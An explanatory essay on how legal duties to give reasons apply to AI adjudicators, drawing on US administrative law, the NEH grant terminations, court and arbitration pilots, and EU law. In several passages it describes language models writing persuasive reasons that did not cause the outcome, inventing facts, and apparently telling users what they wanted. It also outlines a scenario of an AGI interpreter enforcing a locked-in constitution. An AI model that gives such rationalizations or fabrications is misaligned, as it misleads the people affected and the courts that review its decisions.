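# Legal duties to give public reasons, applied to AI adjudicators

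## What a duty to give reasons asks of a decision-maker

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to state, publicly or to the person affected, why a decision was made. Many legal systems place it on officials and judges, and a court may strike down a decision if the reasons are missing, inadequate or false. The duty developed around human decision-makers, but it now also has to fit AI adjudicators, which are AI systems that decide disputes or applications under law, or draft those decisions. Those that courts are now testing use large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and which can produce a ruling and the reasons for it within seconds.

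A recent Canadian case shows what reasons do for the person who receives them. In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026), in an advice column for the *Jamaica Gleaner*, reports that Adé was a postdoctoral research fellow at McMaster University and that the department gave her job duties as its reason for refusing. The department listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting, according to the *Toronto Star* story cited in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

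If the department had told Adé only that her application was refused, she might have suspected her degree, her savings or her language test. She could have applied again with the same papers or paid a lawyer to guess the reason. Because the department gave a reason, she could see at once that it had described a job that wasn't hers, and a letter from her employer would be enough to prove it. A reviewing court could also see the mistake without knowing any immunology.

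The refusal also included a disclaimer that an officer had verified all generated content and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. Adé's lawyer was unpersuaded and said, "I would love to see what the officer saw." Even if we accept the disclaimer, there are two possible explanations for the letter. The officer may have read the invented duties, believed them and refused for that reason. Or the officer may have already decided to refuse on some other ground, and the software filled in the duties afterwards, in a letter that nobody read closely. The wording would be the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the letter accurately records a bad decision or misreports the grounds for a decision whose quality no outsider can judge.

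### Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

A decision-maker's *stated reasons* are the ones it writes down, and its *operative reasons* are the factors that caused the decision. Stated reasons are *faithful* if they match the operative ones, and a *rationalization* if they would justify the decision but did not produce it.

A licensing officer might refuse a bar licence because the applicant once sued the officer's brother, but write truthfully that the street already has four bars. If the law allows her to refuse on that ground, her statement justifies the refusal but has nothing to do with why she refused. If she wrote it to hide the grudge, lawyers would call it a pretext. She may also have half convinced herself that she was worried about the street. She would not then be lying, but the applicant would be no better off.

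*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) draws a similar distinction in different terms. An explanation identifies the factors that led to a decision, while a justification shows why the decision is right and just. The paper then treats explanation as one part of justification and uses "reason-giving" for the two together. This fits an honest official, who defends her decision by reporting what moved her. It doesn't fit the bar licence, where the justification is complete and the explanation is absent, and it is a risky simplification for a machine that can write a justification for almost anything.

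### What the reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors sort the legal literature's justifications for requiring reasons into four groups. First, giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions. Second, it makes due process possible, including notice to the person affected, a chance to contest the decision, and review by a higher body. Third, it respects the agency of both the decision-maker and the person who has to live with the result. Fourth, it strengthens the institution's authority, because people more readily tolerate a ruling when they can see grounds for it. Much of this amounts to a constraint on power, because an official who must account for her decisions cannot so easily decide on a whim.

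Not all of these purposes require faithful reasons. Acceptance of authority requires only good ones, because a skilful rationalization will reconcile a losing party to the result as well as a faithful account would, and possibly better, since its author can choose the most appealing ground. Review by a higher court also mostly requires only good reasons. Judges can use the record and the stated reasons to decide whether the law permits the outcome, but they need the reasons that actually led to the decision when the complaint is one of bias or improper purpose.

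Stated reasons give an applicant useful notice only if they are the reasons behind the decision. Suppose an officer tells a bar applicant that she was refused because the street already has four bars, when the real reason was something else. If she believes the officer, she will find premises on a street with no bars, apply again, and be refused again. She will also struggle to contest the decision, because if she brings evidence that the street has room for a fifth bar, an officer who is set on refusing will find another objection, such as noise. Respect for the applicant's agency also seems to require faithful reasons almost by definition, since giving her a reason that played no part in the decision treats her as someone to be managed.

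The hardest purpose to place is the first, better decisions, and the constraint on power goes with it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe two mechanisms. Having to write slows the decision-maker down and makes her take more care. And a decision-maker who knows that she will have to produce a respectable reason leans towards decisions that have one. The second mechanism works even on someone who rationalizes freely, because an outcome with no respectable reason behind it is closed to her. How much this rules out depends on how many outcomes a competent writer could defend. Where the law and the evidence leave only one, the rationalizer and the honest judge end up in the same place. Where they leave two, the rationalizer picks the one she likes and writes it up. Disputes that people bother to litigate are often of that kind, and software that can draft a decent argument for either side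 takes away what little the write-up used to cost. (Whether writing improves the decisions of human judges is something psychologists have tested by experiment.)

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that reason-giving is a tool for restraining human judgment. It depends on officials who care about their reputations, want their colleagues' approval and dislike being reversed. When a machine decides instead, they conclude, three of the four purposes of giving reasons fail. The remaining purpose is to support the decision-maker's authority, and machine explanations do this too well. The researchers worry that an explanation that wins people over and does nothing else is a means of manipulating them.

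Their argument is narrower than their conclusion. It concerns "end-user explainability", which means explaining to the affected person what an AI system predicted or decided. In many such systems, such as credit-scoring models, the explanation is added after the calculation is finished. An LLM can write its reasons before it states an outcome, and what it has written affects what it writes next. Writing reasons could therefore, in principle, change the decision, as it is supposed to do for a judge, but whether it does depends on how these models work.

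### How a language model decides and explains

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the text is finished. Now give the model a case file, *x*. Many current models begin with a chain of thought, *c*, which is working text that comes before the final answer. Then comes the outcome, *y*, and then, if someone asks for it, a justification fit for publication, *r*. Each is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

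*c* from p(*c* | *x*), then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *c*), then *r* from p(*r* | *x*, *c*, *y*).

The expression p(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability of an outcome *y* given the file *x* and the chain of thought *c*. The chain of thought can therefore affect the outcome, but it does not have to. Something in the file, such as a surname, a postcode or the order in which the parties appear, may already have pushed the model's internal computation so far towards "refused" that the outcome would have been the same whatever the chain of thought contained.

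The published justification is in a weaker position, because the outcome is already in the text when the model starts on *r*, and the model only has to write reasons that fit it. If "refused" were changed to "granted", the model would often write equally fluent reasons for granting. Asking for the reasons before the outcome would only move *r* into the position of *c*, where it can affect the result but need not. Ordinary training doesn't remove the problem either. Developers reward a model for predicting text well, for answers that people rate highly, or for reaching a correct result, and none of these measures compares what the model wrote with the computation that produced it. Researchers have begun to measure how often the two diverge in practice.

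### Courts and arbitrators that use AI

The best-documented court experiment is in Los Angeles County, where the Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a drafting tool in February 2026. The tool, made by the start-up Learned Hand, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Half a dozen civil judges have access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The software condenses hundreds of pages of motions, works from samples of the judge's writing, and can draft a tentative ruling, which the judge must review and edit before adopting it. No rule requires judges to tell the parties that they used the tool. Under state court rules, judges are asked only to consider disclosing it.

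Official descriptions of the pilot are hard to reconcile. In Learned Hand's announcement, the court's executive officer, David Slayton, limits the exploration of AI to "administrative or research support", a phrase that does not fit drafting rulings well. The court told CalMatters that it tests the software on motions that judges have already decided, and that real use is months if not years away. But the contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases and sets out a path to criminal matters, including motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. The Michigan Supreme Court has gone further, using the same software since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, the Los Angeles Times found. The company says courts in ten states use its software.

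When a judge uses AI to draft a ruling, compliance with the duty to give reasons depends a lot on whether the draft comes before or after the decision. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, three judges told Wu that they decide first and have the AI draft afterwards. If so, the judge has her operative reasons before the software writes anything, and the software produces the stated reasons with no information about hers beyond what she has typed in. She can make the draft faithful to her reasons by editing it carefully, but a busy judge can also sign a draft that makes a better argument than the one she relied on.

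When a judge receives a tentative ruling before she has made up her mind, the opposite worry is that the draft will sway her. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that such a draft "greatly influences" how the judge rules, and a judge outside the pilot said that it becomes a psychological reference point even for someone who rejects it. If they are right, the published reasons might be faithful in one sense, because they are what persuaded the judge. But whatever led the model to produce that draft would also have swayed the outcome, and the draft may not mention it.

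Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, has a fair reply. He concedes that his machine may be biased but says its advantage over humans is that "we can test it". Testers can easily have software decide the same application again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, which they cannot do with an immigration officer. The company had not published its own test results when CalMatters reported in May 2026, so for now outsiders cannot use this advantage.

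*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 federal judges, randomly sampled from the 1,738 in the courts studied. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed in the survey. Legal research was by far the most common use, at 30%. About one in four respondents had no official policy on AI for their chambers.

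These figures may not be representative. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, or judges who use it may have preferred not to, and only six appeals judges replied. If none of the judges who ignored the survey had ever used the tools, the share of users in the sample would fall to about 14%. That is surely too low, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is at this response rate. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, a co-author of the survey, is also one of the judges who told Wu they use AI to draft rulings.

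Arbitration, where parties agree to have a private adjudicator settle their dispute, has moved faster than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The association trained the AI on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describes the AI arbitrator's own rulebook, in force since 18 February 2026. Both sides must opt in. They exchange written submissions, the AI summarises the claims and the evidence, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI then produces a preliminary decision. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has selected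 from the association's roster, reviews and revises the decision and issues it as the award.

Letting parties correct the summaries makes the decision easier to contest, and it is unusual because it happens before the decision is made. Adé would have caught the control circuits at that stage. But parties can correct only the AI's account of the facts, not the weight it gave them. The human reviewer is the safeguard for the rest, and outsiders can't easily tell how much reviewing goes on, because a diligent arbitrator and a negligent one would both sign a well-reasoned award. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award that contains no glaring errors.

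### A permanent interpreter of a founding text

A person can overrule any of these systems, but that might not be true of a system described in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which restates an argument that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose a dominant world power wants a constitution to hold indefinitely. It could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The AGI would understand the constitution, aim to enforce it, and have the means to do so. Military and police AIs would obey the constitution and listen to the AGI whenever a dispute arose or the text was unclear. The power would keep copies of the original AGI in several places and reload one from time to time to check that the AIs then in charge had not drifted from their original goals. A single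 country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in this way.

The essay presents this as a possibility, and it assumes that the builders can give the AGI the goal they intend, which nobody knows how to guarantee. But it describes a distinct kind of adjudicator, which interprets a founding text (a constitution or charter) that it cannot itself amend, with no court above it and no successor expected. Forethought compares the reloading step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. But by 1791 the living Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Founding texts leave questions open, and whoever answers them adds something. A reloaded copy can show that today's interpreter still reads the text as the first one did, but not that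 the first reading was sound or that either copy's stated reasons are its actual reasons.

Reason-giving loses several of its purposes in this setting, because there is no higher body to review the ruling and nowhere else to apply. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that reasons matter even more when there is no appeal, since the losing side can then only criticize the ruling in public. For that criticism to be effective, the reasons have to be faithful, meaning that they report what in fact led the interpreter to its ruling. People who knew this would have some chance of telling an interpretation from an amendment that the interpreter had no power to make. If the reasons were good but not faithful, the meaning of the text could shift a little with each ruling while every published opinion remained persuasive.

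## Reasons and hard-look review in United States administrative law

Federal agencies in the United States are close to the opposite extreme from an interpreter with no court above it. They decide benefit claims, licences and grants, and they make national rules. A person harmed by a decision or rule can usually ask a federal court to set it aside on the ground that the agency explained it badly.

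The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 contains three duties to explain, all in title 5 of the US Code. Section 555(e) requires an agency that turns down a written application or petition to send prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are self-explanatory. Section 553(c) requires an agency that makes a rule after inviting public comment to include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Section 557(c) requires findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion in formal proceedings, which resemble trials.

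These provisions specify what the agency must produce, but not who writes it or how, so a statement written by an LLM could meet their wording. The stricter requirements in American law come from section 706(2)(A), which directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Judges read those words, together with older case law, to mean that an agency must defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and that the record must support those reasons.

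### The reasons given at the time

The contemporaneous-reasons rule is older than the APA and comes from a dispute over the reorganization of a utility holding company. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the reorganization, the company's managers, including C. T. Chenery, bought preferred stock. The SEC refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company on the same terms as everyone else, saying that courts had long held fiduciaries to such a rule. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had not established that rule. The government's lawyers argued that the SEC's experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it, and sent the case back.

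The SEC then reissued the order, this time citing its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Court upheld it in a second *Chenery* decision (1947).

The rule makes sense because Congress gave the decision to the SEC, not to its lawyers, and an argument that a lawyer thinks of three years later cannot have influenced the commissioners. But the rule concerns only when a reason was given, and a reason that an official writes on the day of the decision can still be a rationalization. Timing used to be fair evidence that a stated reason was the real one, since an official who had to write something on the spot would mostly write what she was thinking. It is much weaker evidence now that software can draft a rationalization in seconds, before the decision letter goes out. Courts also seldom look behind a stated reason. *Morgan* (1941) discourages questioning officials about their thinking,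 and the exceptions in *Overton Park* (1971) and the census citizenship case (2019) are narrow.

### *State Farm* and the four failures

In hard-look review, a court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice in a way the record supports. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. By 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's agency in charge, knew that carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict much gain in safety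 for a cost of about $1 billion. It rescinded the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

The Court said that an agency's decision normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or gave one so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

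The Court did not fault NHTSA for considering forbidden factors. The statute was about safety, so merely wishing to help carmakers through a slump would not have been a permissible reason. The Reagan administration had announced its review of the rule as part of a package of help for the car industry. But NHTSA gave only safety and cost as its written reasons, and the Court thought the agency was right to weigh both.

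The justices unanimously found NHTSA's decision invalid because the agency had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts were the trouble, NHTSA could have required airbags instead, but its statement did not discuss that option.

The Court split five to four on the evidence about belts. NHTSA doubted that detachable automatic belts would raise usage much. Yet usage had more than doubled in cars that already had automatic belts, and the majority expected inertia to help, since a driver must buckle an ordinary belt on every trip but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. NHTSA could discount the usage figures because many of those drivers had chosen automatic belts themselves, but it still had to explain why inertia would not matter. The four dissenters on this point found its explanation adequate.

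The Court did not need the last failure, implausibility, which would have applied if NHTSA had claimed, for example, that people are safer without seat belts.

The usual remedy is remand, in which the court sets the decision aside and returns the matter to the agency, or occasionally leaves the decision in force while the agency tries again. The agency can then change its decision or keep it and give better reasons. After *State Farm*, the department adopted a new rule in 1984 that required passive restraints unless enough states passed seatbelt laws. After the first *Chenery* case, the agency reached the same result for different reasons. In a 1990 study of federal appeals, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers won major changes after about 40% of remands. So requiring an agency to explain itself again often changes the outcome, at least when the new explanation takes its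 staff a year or two.

### How hard courts look now

The Supreme Court has recently varied in how strictly it reviews agencies' reasons. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a federal plan to limit ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed the plan for 23 states, but litigation had since removed 12. Commenters had asked whether the required controls would still be cost-effective if states dropped out. The Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Barrett, dissenting, replied that the record showed the agency's method did not depend on the number of states. Under the majority's approach, one inadequate answer in a very large record can stop a national rule.

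The Supreme Court was more deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the board for saying too little about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail such reviews need. The case concerned only the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate what they then decide. Even so, courts may become less inclined to demand long records in other areas of law.

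Courts apply a different standard to questions of law. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading counts only so far as it persuades them. An AI that interprets statutes for an agency would therefore get no deference for its conclusions. It could still influence a judge through the quality of its argument, the area where fluent software is most useful.

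A recipient of a terminated federal grant may have a sound complaint about the government's reasons but no court with the power to act on it. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reported that a judge found directives behind the termination of National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered funding for some of the grants restored. In August 2025 the Supreme Court left the ruling against the agency's guidance in place but suspended the part that restored the grants. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the outcome, thought that challenges to the terminations themselves probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. That court awards money and generally can't set a decision aside for bad reasoning. The Supreme Court's order was provisional, so this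 could change.

### The cancelled humanities grants

That uncertainty shaped the best-documented case so far of a government using an LLM to produce reasons. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, learned that their grants, worth over $100 million in total, had been terminated. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held the terminations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

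Executive orders issued in January 2025 directed agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated the grants made since 2021 by how much they involved these subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or with grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

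To find more grants to cancel, Fox pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read a single grant application.

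ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the digitizing of old Boston Pops broadcasts, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a series of talks on Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a reading programme that served veterans in West Texas, explaining that the programme focused on veterans. McMahon cited the contrast between the two veterans' projects as evidence that race had made the difference. She also inferred, but did not find, that ChatGPT had probably picked up from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for termination, and had supplied rationales to satisfy them. The West Texas answer shows, however, that the prompt did not always produce a yes.

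The grantees saw none of it. One version of their letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. Nobody had checked whether any grantee had complied, and the letter did not mention DEI. Kémy Adé could see at once that her refusal described someone else's job, but these letters gave grantees no details to correct.

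DOGE staff had typed the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, on the letters. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and when lawyers showed him some of them, he agreed that they made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare projects with no DEI component, while conceding in the same email that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

The operative reasons for the terminations came out through the record. An agency whose decision is under review must give the court everything that its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, which did not show who had chosen the grants to terminate, by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. In December 2025 McMahon, citing *State Farm* and the rule against after-the-fact reasons, held that she could not review the terminations on that record, and ordered the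 government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which contained the first reference to ChatGPT in the case.

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had pasted the answers word for word into the lists he used to select grants. The government could not identify a single case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon held that when officials adopt an AI's classifications, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

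The judge ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because they penalized grantees for a disfavoured viewpoint and for their perceived association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's equal-protection guarantee because they used race, religion, sex and other protected traits as criteria. They also exceeded DOGE's legal power because Congress had given authority over the grants to NEH's chairperson. The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters but not to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

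McMahon's final opinion sets out the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious but does not decide it. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, she had found the APA claim likely to succeed so far as it rested on the First Amendment violation. But the Supreme Court's emergency orders had put her jurisdiction over the claim in doubt, and a ruling on it would have won the grantees nothing more, so she chose to wait until the justices decide the jurisdictional question in full. She also left open whether DOGE is an "agency" under the APA. If it is not, the Act's duties to explain do not bind it.

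The case is therefore not precedent on whether LLM-written reasons can survive hard-look review, but it does bear on who counts as having made a decision. McDonald claimed that he made the final decisions, and McMahon disbelieved him partly because he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. An official who signs whatever an AI adjudicator drafts would be in the same position if she could not explain why one applicant won and another lost. Where a statute gives the decision to a particular officer, a challenger could argue that the officer never made it.

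### Plans to write rules with language models

A grant termination needs only a letter, but a regulation needs a published justification that can run to hundreds of pages. Officials want LLMs to write those justifications too. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation, which lost *State Farm*, planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the rules need only be "good enough".

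Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes a wider effort by DOGE and other agencies to repeal regulations with LLMs and barely any human oversight. He reads the NEH case as a warning that such plans will fail in court. In his view agencies may use an LLM to survey research, find weaknesses in a draft or write analysis, but only so far as accountable officials can check its work. (He ties all of the more than 1,400 terminations to ChatGPT's answers. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone.)

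Ascher's standard is sensible advice to agencies, but a judge also needs to know how strict review should be. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that review should be stricter the more discretion Congress gave the agency, the more substantive the AI's work was, and the more the subject affects people's rights or safety. They call these three factors preliminary. Both work at Democracy Forward, a group that litigates over federal policy.

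Courts usually defer more to an agency with broad discretion, because Congress trusted it to make value judgments, but the first factor reverses this. Orbea and Froude argue that Congress trusted the agency, not its software, so the more value judgments a decision needs, the more a court should ask whether software made them. That seems right, however capable the software is. They also argue that current AI cannot weigh evidence and give reasons, because developers build it to predict the next word. This argument is weaker because it rests on how the systems work internally rather than on how well they perform, and it will persuade fewer judges as the systems' drafts improve.

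Their second factor separates drafting a rule, which they find worrying, from summarizing documents or retrieving facts, which they compare to a search on Google or Westlaw. Summarizing may be riskier than they allow. Suppose an agency receives 40,000 comments on a proposed rule and an LLM condenses them into thirty pages. If the summary leaves out the one comment that proposes airbags, the officials will never consider airbags and will unknowingly repeat the agency's central error in *State Farm*. Staff can check a retrieved fact against its source, but they would have to read the comments to find an omission.

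Any such test also requires the court to know what the AI did. In the NEH case, finding this out took a court order, several thousand documents and sworn testimony. An agency that uses an LLM carefully and keeps few records of that use would be harder to catch.

### If reasons cost nothing to write

The deeper worry is about hard-look review itself, which developed when a reasoned record took a great deal of labour to produce. Scholars have complained since the early 1990s that this labour "ossifies" regulation, meaning that agencies avoid making or updating rules because justifying them takes years. But the labour also screened out bad decisions. An agency that wanted a poorly supported rule had to pay people for months to build the case, and the weaker the evidence, the longer it took. An LLM reduces the work of justifying any outcome, and probably reduces it most for the outcomes that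 were hardest to defend. Remand also becomes less of a deterrent if the agency can produce new reasons within hours.

The reply is that courts check reasons against evidence, and fluent prose cannot supply evidence. How far this holds depends on which of the four failures a court is looking for. The check for forbidden factors offers little protection, since any competent writer leaves them out, as NHTSA did. The check for implausibility catches only absurd explanations, and LLMs rarely sound absurd when given room to write. (Fox allowed 120 characters.) Omissions are easy to repair, because a model that has read all the comments can list every alternative and reject each in a paragraph. A model could have written NHTSA's missing discussion of airbags in seconds, and could have produced some answer to the question that the EPA left open in *Ohio* just as quickly.

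The reply is strong on the remaining ground, conflict with the evidence. However NHTSA words its reasons, belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. An agency that repairs an omission also exposes itself to this check. When NHTSA said nothing about airbags, the Court could test only the omission. Once NHTSA writes that airbags would not help, a judge can compare that statement with the department's own earlier findings that they would save thousands of lives.

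But the evidence has to settle the question, and often it doesn't. Nobody in 1981 knew how many drivers would unhook their belts, and the justices split on whether NHTSA had explained its prediction well enough. An LLM can produce an argument for either side of such a question. Someone also has to present the contrary evidence to the court. Insurers with money and experts did this in *State Farm*, but a person whose benefits an AI adjudicator has cut off may have a doctor's letter and no lawyer. Judges also have to be willing to read closely, which *Seven County* discourages in at least one large field.

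The NEH case does not settle how well the check works, because the rationales were so poor. A judge needed no expertise to see that a history of plastics has little to do with diversity. A stronger model, given the full applications and a page for each answer, could have written a respectable rationale for cancelling most of the 1,057 grants, even though DOGE's preference for cancelling them would have been the same. A challenge would then have had to rest entirely on the emails and testimony.

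Industry groups and charities that challenge a rule can also use an LLM, to check whether a thousand-page justification contradicts the agency's own data. That used to take a team of lawyers. LLMs also let challengers file many more objections, and after *Ohio* an agency that leaves a serious objection unanswered risks losing in court. It is hard to predict whether LLMs will help agencies or their opponents more. Either way, the record gets longer, and a judge still has to find where the explanation and the evidence disagree.

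## The duty to state reasons in European Union and common-law administration

In an American hard-look case, a judge examines the explanation and the evidence together, whereas European Union courts ask separately whether an institution gave adequate reasons and whether those reasons were right.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), cited in older judgments as Article 190, requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The duty covers legislation as well as individual decisions, whereas neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has to explain its statutes. Article 41(2)(c) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a person's right to good administration. That article binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, while a national licensing board is subject mainly to national law.

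### The reasoning that the institution followed

The usual statement of the test in EU law comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Sytraval and Brink's France* (1998). French security firms had complained that the state subsidized Sécuripost, a company set up by the post office, by lending it staff, premises and money on easy terms. The European Commission found no state aid and closed the file. The Court held that a statement of reasons must disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can learn why it acted and a court can review the decision. The detail required depends on the context, including what the measure does and how much the people affected need an explanation. The Commission could ignore points that were plainly irrelevant or secondary, but it had to tell the firms why their facts and arguments did not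 show any state aid.

Two other judgments show how much the required explanation can vary. In 1994 the European Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that approved German restrictions on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The Commission had described the German rules and declared that they met the Treaty's conditions, without explaining why. In 1996, however, the Court held that an institution need not justify every technical choice in a measure if the measure makes its main objective clear.

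An LLM could easily meet this standard, because most decisions that fail it are bare assertions, and a model can turn an assertion into three paragraphs of argument. *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) contains a stronger safeguard. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. The university could avoid customs duty only if no European manufacturer made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. German customs demanded DM 31,110 in duty, and after the university objected, the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

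The Court of Justice found three faults. First, the Commission's statement of reasons reproduced the wording of an earlier decision, so the university could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake. Second, the Commission had given the university no chance to explain what it needed the microscope for. Third, the Commission admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments, but nothing showed that these experts knew chemistry or biology or had consulted anyone who did. The Commission had therefore failed in its duty to examine the case carefully and impartially.

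An LLM can easily avoid the copied wording by writing new text for every applicant, but this does not reduce the agency's dependence on advice. An agency that always follows its AI adjudicator, and has no other means of judging the application, is in the Commission's position. It would have to show that the system was competent in the field and that the applicant could respond to the material the system used. The duty of careful examination therefore constrains an agency that uses AI more than the duty to state reasons does.

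### Clear reasons and correct reasons

The lower court in *Sytraval* had annulled the Commission's decision partly because it found the reasons unconvincing. The Court of Justice held that this confused the duty to state reasons, which is an essential procedural requirement, with the question of whether the reasons are correct, which concerns the substance of the decision. It still upheld the annulment because the reasons were also incomplete. The European Court of First Instance's *Cipeke v Commission* (1997) makes the same distinction between stating reasons and their correctness.

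EU courts have good grounds for treating a failure to state reasons separately from an error in those reasons. A court cannot judge whether reasons are correct until it knows what they are, so it must raise a failure to state them even if no party has complained. The challenger must allege errors of substance, and in technically complex fields the courts traditionally intervene only if the error is manifest. If judges could call a weak argument an inadequate statement of reasons, they could avoid that limit whenever they disagreed with the Commission.

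*Kadi II* (2013) illustrates the difference between giving specific reasons and having evidence for them. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court required reasons that were individual, specific and concrete. It rejected one allegation, about firms in Albania that funded extremists, as too vague because the allegation didn't identify the firms or the extremists, or give any dates. The other allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer in detail, which he did, and they failed because the EU authorities had no evidence to support them.

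A clear but wrong reason satisfies Article 296, and a court will catch the error only if someone challenges the reason's substance. A reason that is clear and correct can pass both checks even if it had no influence on the decision. Suppose an EU agency refuses to authorize a food additive and writes, accurately, that the toxicity study was too short. The agency's AI adjudicator, however, would have accepted an equally short study from a better-known company. The applicant could allege misuse of powers, but she would need objective evidence that the agency mainly pursued a purpose other than the one it stated. The officials had no such purpose, since they had only signed the draft. Unequal treatment is a more promising complaint, but she would first have to find out about the other company.

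The wording of the test seems to rule this out. It requires "the reasoning followed by the institution", which most naturally means the reasons on which the institution actually acted. In practice, though, judges test whether the statement is clear, because they can assess that from the text.

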